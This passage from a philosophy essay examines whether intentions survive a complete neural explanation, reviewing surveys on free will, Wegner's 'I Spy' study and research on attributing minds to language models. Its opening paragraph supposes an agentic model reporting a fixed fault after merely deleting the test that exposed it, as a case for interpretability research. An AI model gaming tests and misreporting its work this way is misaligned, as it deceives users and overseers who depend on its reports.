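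Smith and colleagues explain why the evidence is harder to get for language models than for animals. We can often work out what an animal believes from what it wants and what it does, and we can usually guess that it wants food or safety. We don't know what a language model wants, if it wants anything. What it seems to believe can change with a few words of instruction, and a model that only converses has no actions apart from what it says. Smith and colleagues therefore suggest studying models that act as agents, for example by writing and running software. Such a model might report that it had fixed a fault when it had only deleted the test that revealed it. Researchers could then look inside the model for a state that led to the deletion, and check whether changing that state also changed the report.

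## Whether the appearance of intention would survive

Malcolm admits that speech tends to seem like mere sound to him when he pictures neurons producing it, and that a false picture may be the cause. Movements likewise stop seeming like actions to him. He says other people have this experience too, especially if they imagine a technician controlling the sounds.

How speech seems to Malcolm doesn't settle whether the speaker means anything. If we repeat the word "kettle" thirty times, it starts to sound like noise, but it still has its meaning. The appearance of intention can likewise fade while the intention remains, and it can also arise where there is no intention. Freire and colleagues recall an animation by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel in which simple shapes move about a screen. Viewers saw the shapes chase, fight and escape from one another, although a drawn triangle doesn't intend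 to escape from anything.

Whether the appearance of intention would survive a complete physical account is a separate question, and one for psychologists. Malcolm expected that it wouldn't, at least after technicians had explained enough of what people do.

### Strawson's two attitudes

P. F. Strawson described a related change in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). If a man treads on my hand, it may hurt just as much whether he slipped or meant to, but I will resent it only if he meant to or didn't care. Resentment, gratitude and forgiveness all depend on what we think other people intend towards us, and Strawson thought they were part of dealing with someone as a person. The alternative is to regard him as something to be managed, treated or trained. We do this with people who are severely deranged, and sometimes with anyone, out of curiosity or to escape the strain of being involved with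 them. Strawson doubted that a general belief in determinism could make us regard everyone that way all the time.

We can manage someone and still see his intentions. A prison governor may treat an inmate's escape plan purely as a security problem, but she still takes it to be a plan. So even if neuroscience made us more inclined to manage one another, we might go on seeing each other's intentions.

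There is some evidence that doubting free will changes how people want to treat wrongdoers. In four studies, Shariff, Greene and colleagues (2014) found that people who believe less in free will are also less retributive about punishment. But someone can want a thief to suffer less without doubting that he intended to steal. Other reported effects of such beliefs have been less reliable. Vohs and Schooler (2008) found that people cheated and stole more after the researchers had undermined their belief in free will, but Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) looked for an effect on moral behaviour and didn't find one.

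### A woman whose every decision is predicted

In three experiments reported in *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'*, Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter (2014) asked volunteers about a case very like the technician's scan, in which someone with a brain scanner could perfectly predict a person's decisions. Most volunteers said that the person still acted freely and was responsible, unless the predictor could also manipulate what she did. Their answers were similar when the story emphasised that the mind is physical, and when mindreaders replaced the brain scanner.

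In *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, Nahmias and Thompson imagine a woman called Jill who wears a brain-scanning cap for a month. Neuroscientists use it to predict everything she will think or decide before she is aware of it. They are never wrong, but they can't change anything in her brain. On election day they see that she is about to vote for Green for Governor, and she does. Sometimes she tries to trick them by changing her mind at the last second, and they predict that too.

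The researchers gave the story to 147 students at Georgia State University and analysed the answers of the 122 who passed checks on their attention and understanding.

| Statement | Students who agreed |
|---|---|
| Jill voted for Governor of her own free will | 91% |
| Jill was the cause of how she voted for Governor | 85.2% |
| When the scientists predicted what Jill did, her reasons had no effect on it | 21.4% |
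| If the technology existed, it would show that brain states cause each decision | 65.6% |
| If the technology existed, people's reasons would have no effect on what they did | 15.5% |

Few students shared Malcolm's view that a complete neural explanation leaves people's reasons with no effect. While 65.6% agreed with the fourth statement, that brain states cause our decisions, only 15.5% agreed with the fifth, that our reasons have no effect. At least half of the students therefore agreed with the fourth statement but not the fifth.

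Another 166 people read a version in which the scientists could also alter Jill's decisions without her noticing. When the scientists altered her vote, 80.2% of these readers said she lacked free will, and 59.4% said her reasons played no role. Even when the scientists left a decision alone, only 74.3% said she made it freely, compared with 91% in the original version. This fits Malcolm's remark about the technician, since he found that speech seemed least like speech when he imagined it being controlled.

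Nahmias and Thompson think that people feel threatened by an explanation of someone's actions only when it seems to leave out that person's reasons. They support this with a 2007 study by Nahmias, Coates and Kvaran, in which people read that an agent's actions were caused either by thoughts, desires and plans or by chemical reactions and neural processes. Earlier events determined everything in both versions, yet people were more likely to call the agent free and responsible when they read about thoughts and desires.

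This may be part of what happened to Malcolm. He pictured neurons and sounds, and nothing in the picture looked like someone trying to say something. But the 2007 result doesn't prove that the volunteers who read about neurons were wrong. If somebody explains a man's behaviour entirely by chemical reactions, it is natural to suppose that he had a seizure or took a drug, and that his reasons played no part.

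### Whether the volunteers took in the story

Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2017), in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, argue that many volunteers had not accepted that Jill was perfectly predictable. In their first experiment, 102 people read either that scientists had predicted her vote or that they had manipulated it. Of those who read about prediction, 94% said that she chose freely. Among those who thought she was free, 69% said that she could have voted for someone else even after the brain activity that predicted her vote had occurred, and 84% said that she could have changed her mind after becoming aware of how she was going to vote.

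Rose and colleagues conclude that people assume free choices are undetermined and read this assumption into the story. If so, the surveys don't show how people would react to a complete trace, because many volunteers imagined an incomplete one.

But volunteers can say that Jill could have changed her mind without denying the story. In Nahmias and Thompson's version, she sometimes does change her mind, and the scientists predict that too. A volunteer might mean that she could have voted differently if she had wanted to, in which case the scan would also have been different. Of those who thought Jill was free, 75% also agreed that she would definitely have voted for another candidate if her brain had shown the pattern of activity corresponding to that vote.

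A simpler story, in which Jill presses a button with her left or right hand, gave mixed results. Almost everyone who read that the scientists merely predicted her choice said that she made it freely, and 62% of these people said that she could have changed her mind. But only 24% said that she could have used her other hand once the predictive brain activity had occurred, which is no more than the 29% among those who read that the scientists controlled her.

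The best evidence for Rose and colleagues' view comes from asking directly whether someone with exactly the same brain activity as Jill could still decide to use her right hand. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral, the average answer was 5.2 when the scientists predicted her choice and 3.1 when they controlled it. The first figure is hard to reconcile with a prediction that can't fail.

In their last experiment, volunteers imagined the universe starting again from just before Jill decides, with everything the same, and estimated the chance that she would use her right hand this time. When the scientists in the scenario had only predicted her choice, 69% of volunteers gave a figure other than 0% or 100%. The researchers took this to mean that these people thought her choice was undetermined, but some of them may have been unsure what would happen. The question also seems to have confused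 people, because the average estimate was 54% even when the scientists had controlled Jill and made her use her left hand the first time.

*Do we have (in)compatibilist intuitions?* describes similar problems in an early pilot study. Volunteers read a story in which a supercomputer predicts, twenty years before a man called Jeremy is born, that he will rob a bank. Some said that this was impossible because Jeremy must have free will. It isn't clear that better stories would help. *Failure to Comprehend Determinism or Failure to Measure Comprehension?* discusses the pessimistic view that volunteers lack the necessary concepts, so no story could reveal what they think about determinism.

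Although they disagree, both sides give reason to expect the appearance of intention to survive. Nahmias and Thompson think most people have no firm theory of what reasons are made of, so learning that they are made of brain activity wouldn't change their view of reasons much. People may be surprised to hear that a table is mostly empty space, but they don't conclude that its solidity is an illusion. Rose and colleagues instead expect people to go on thinking of choices as undetermined even if they accept that neuroscience can predict those choices perfectly. They compare this with the habit of seeing purposes in nature. In one study, even professional scientists sometimes accepted statements such as "The sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life" when they had to answer quickly.

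Malcolm's prediction looks too pessimistic on either account. But the volunteers spent only a few minutes with a story, so we can't infer from their responses how people would feel after living for years among technicians who were always right.

### Explaining how a machine works

Researchers can explain to people how a language model actually works and test whether this changes how much of a mind they think it has. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) did so in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, with 470 American adults who had no special knowledge of AI. Some watched a video of less than five minutes that presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. Others watched one that presented them as tools or as companions, and the rest watched no video. The researchers based the three videos on Dennett's physical,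 design and intentional stances. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

Learning about the mechanism didn't lower the ratings. The average was 2.44 among people who watched no video, 2.40 among everyone who had not seen the companion video, and 2.76 among those who had. The same pattern appeared nine months later with 604 new participants.

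This result is weaker evidence about intentions than it seems. "Having intentions" belonged to a group of capacities, along with free will and self-awareness, that people mostly denied to language models from the start. The group's average rating was only 1.75, so it had little room to fall. The ratings for capacities such as reasoning and remembering are better evidence, because they averaged 4.60 and could have fallen much further. The machine video made no clear difference to them either.

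In the second study, participants answered factual questions with the help of a fictitious language model, whose explanations sometimes contradicted its answers. Those who had watched the machine video were less inclined to go along with these inconsistent responses. So learning how a system works can change how much people trust it, even if it doesn't change how much of a mind they think it has.

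Other findings suggest that people readily see minds in machines. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Colombatto and Fleming found in 2024 that most of a representative American sample attributed some degree of experience to ChatGPT, and that more frequent users attributed more. Using ChatGPT may lead people to see a mind in it, or those who already see one may enjoy using it more. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), people described the explanations they would expect from a household robot. Between two thirds and three quarters of these explanations were anthropomorphic, even for the robot that looked least human.

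Freire and colleagues compare hearing a mind in fluent text to seeing a face in a cloud, and suggest that we may keep hearing one even when we know we are talking to a computer. This gives some support to Strawson's view that our ways of responding to people are hard to give up. But it also means that if we still saw intentions in one another after a complete physical trace, that alone would not be evidence that we had them.

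### The feeling of having meant to

The woman also feels that she is filling the kettle on purpose, but she might lose that feeling if she learned about the technician's scan.

Olson (2016) describes an experiment in which researchers told 60 people that a brain scanner could read and influence their thoughts. The scanner was fake. In one task it appeared to guess the numbers people had chosen, and in a similar task it appeared to influence their choices. People felt less control over their decisions, and took longer to make them, when they thought the machine was influencing them. The results were the same in a second study. As in the surveys about Jill, control was more disturbing than prediction, but here people were judging their own choices.

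If a fake scanner can weaken the feeling of choosing, that feeling can't be a direct perception of what caused the choice. Wegner's theory is that we infer that we willed an action, and feel that we did, if we had a thought about it just beforehand, the thought matches what we did, and we notice no other cause. *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility* separates research on the experience of acting from research, such as Libet's, on when people decide. Wegner's best-known experiment belongs to the first kind.

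In Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley's "I Spy" study, published in 1999, a volunteer and a partner who was secretly working for the researchers rested their fingers on a small board attached to a computer mouse. They moved a cursor slowly over a picture of many small objects, stopping every so often. After each stop, the volunteer rated how much she had intended it. On some trials, the researchers had secretly told her partner to stop at a particular object, such as a swan, and the volunteer heard the word "swan" through her headphones. She was more inclined to say that she had intended the stop if she heard the word one or five seconds before it than if she heard the word thirty seconds before it or one second after it.

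Wegner's theory predicts the timing effect, but the experiment only weakly supports his larger claim that conscious will is an illusion. The ratings were around the middle of the scale, so volunteers were far from certain that they had intended the stops. They also had little evidence to judge by, because two people were moving one mouse. Eddy Nahmias objected in a 2002 review of Wegner's work that mistakes made in unusual conditions don't show that the feeling is mistaken in ordinary life. We learn a lot about vision from visual illusions, but they don't show that we never see what is in front of us.

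"I Spy" is also difficult to use as an argument that intentions do nothing, because the experiment works only if the intentions of the volunteer's partner affect what he does. The cursor stopped at the swan because the partner intended to stop it there, and the volunteer was wrong about whose intention it was.

Kansala, Cicek and colleagues (2026) go further than Wegner. In *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism*, they suggest that we learn to feel free in the way that B. F. Skinner's pigeons learned superstitions. In 1948 Skinner described hungry pigeons that received food at regular intervals, regardless of what they did. Each bird began to repeat what it had been doing just before the food arrived, such as turning round or pecking the air. Kansala and colleagues propose that activity in the brain areas that prepare and produce movement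 follows a similar sequence, and that we come to treat the experience of willing as a cause because movement reliably follows it. They compare this to thinking that the flash of lightning causes the thunder, when an electrical discharge causes both.

Kansala and colleagues offer a theory, not an experimental finding. They assume from the start that our decisions are determined and ask why we would still feel free. They argue that the experience of willing has no causal power because it arises after brain activity that predicts the action. But something that arises after a process starts can still affect how it ends, as people show when they cancel a movement they have begun to prepare.

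The comparison with pigeons also needs evidence that nobody yet has. We know that turning round didn't bring the food, because the food would have come if the bird had stood still. To show that the experience of willing likewise doesn't cause movement, researchers would have to remove the experience, leave everything else in place, and find that the person still moved as before. Kansala and colleagues mention a suggestive experiment in which researchers stimulated one side of the motor cortex while people chose which index finger to move. The stimulation made people more likely to move the finger on the opposite side, yet they still felt that they had chosen freely.

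These people were wrong about what determined which finger they moved. They still intended to move one finger or the other, as the experimenter had asked, and they would presumably have kept both fingers still if told to.

People also make the opposite mistake. *Free Will, Determinism, and Epiphenomenalism* gives the example of a driver who swerves to avoid a pedestrian and becomes aware of what she is doing only afterwards. She had no feeling of deciding to swerve, although on many accounts she swerved intentionally. The feeling and the intention can therefore come apart in both directions:

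| | Her own intention guided the movement | It did not |
|---|---|---|
| She feels that she meant to do it | She fills the kettle | Her partner stops the cursor at the swan |
| She has no such feeling at the time | She swerves to avoid a pedestrian | Her knee jerks when a doctor taps it |

A mistaken feeling of authorship shows that we can't always tell from how an action feels whether we intended it. It would show that intentions have no effect only if the feeling were itself the intention, and the case of the swerving driver is a reason to think it isn't.

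If Wegner and Kansala are completely right about the feeling, the technician could switch off the woman's sense that she was acting on purpose, and she would still fill the kettle. To show that her *intention* did nothing, he would have to switch off whatever made her check the milk and look for a saucepan when the kettle leaked, and find that she still made tea.
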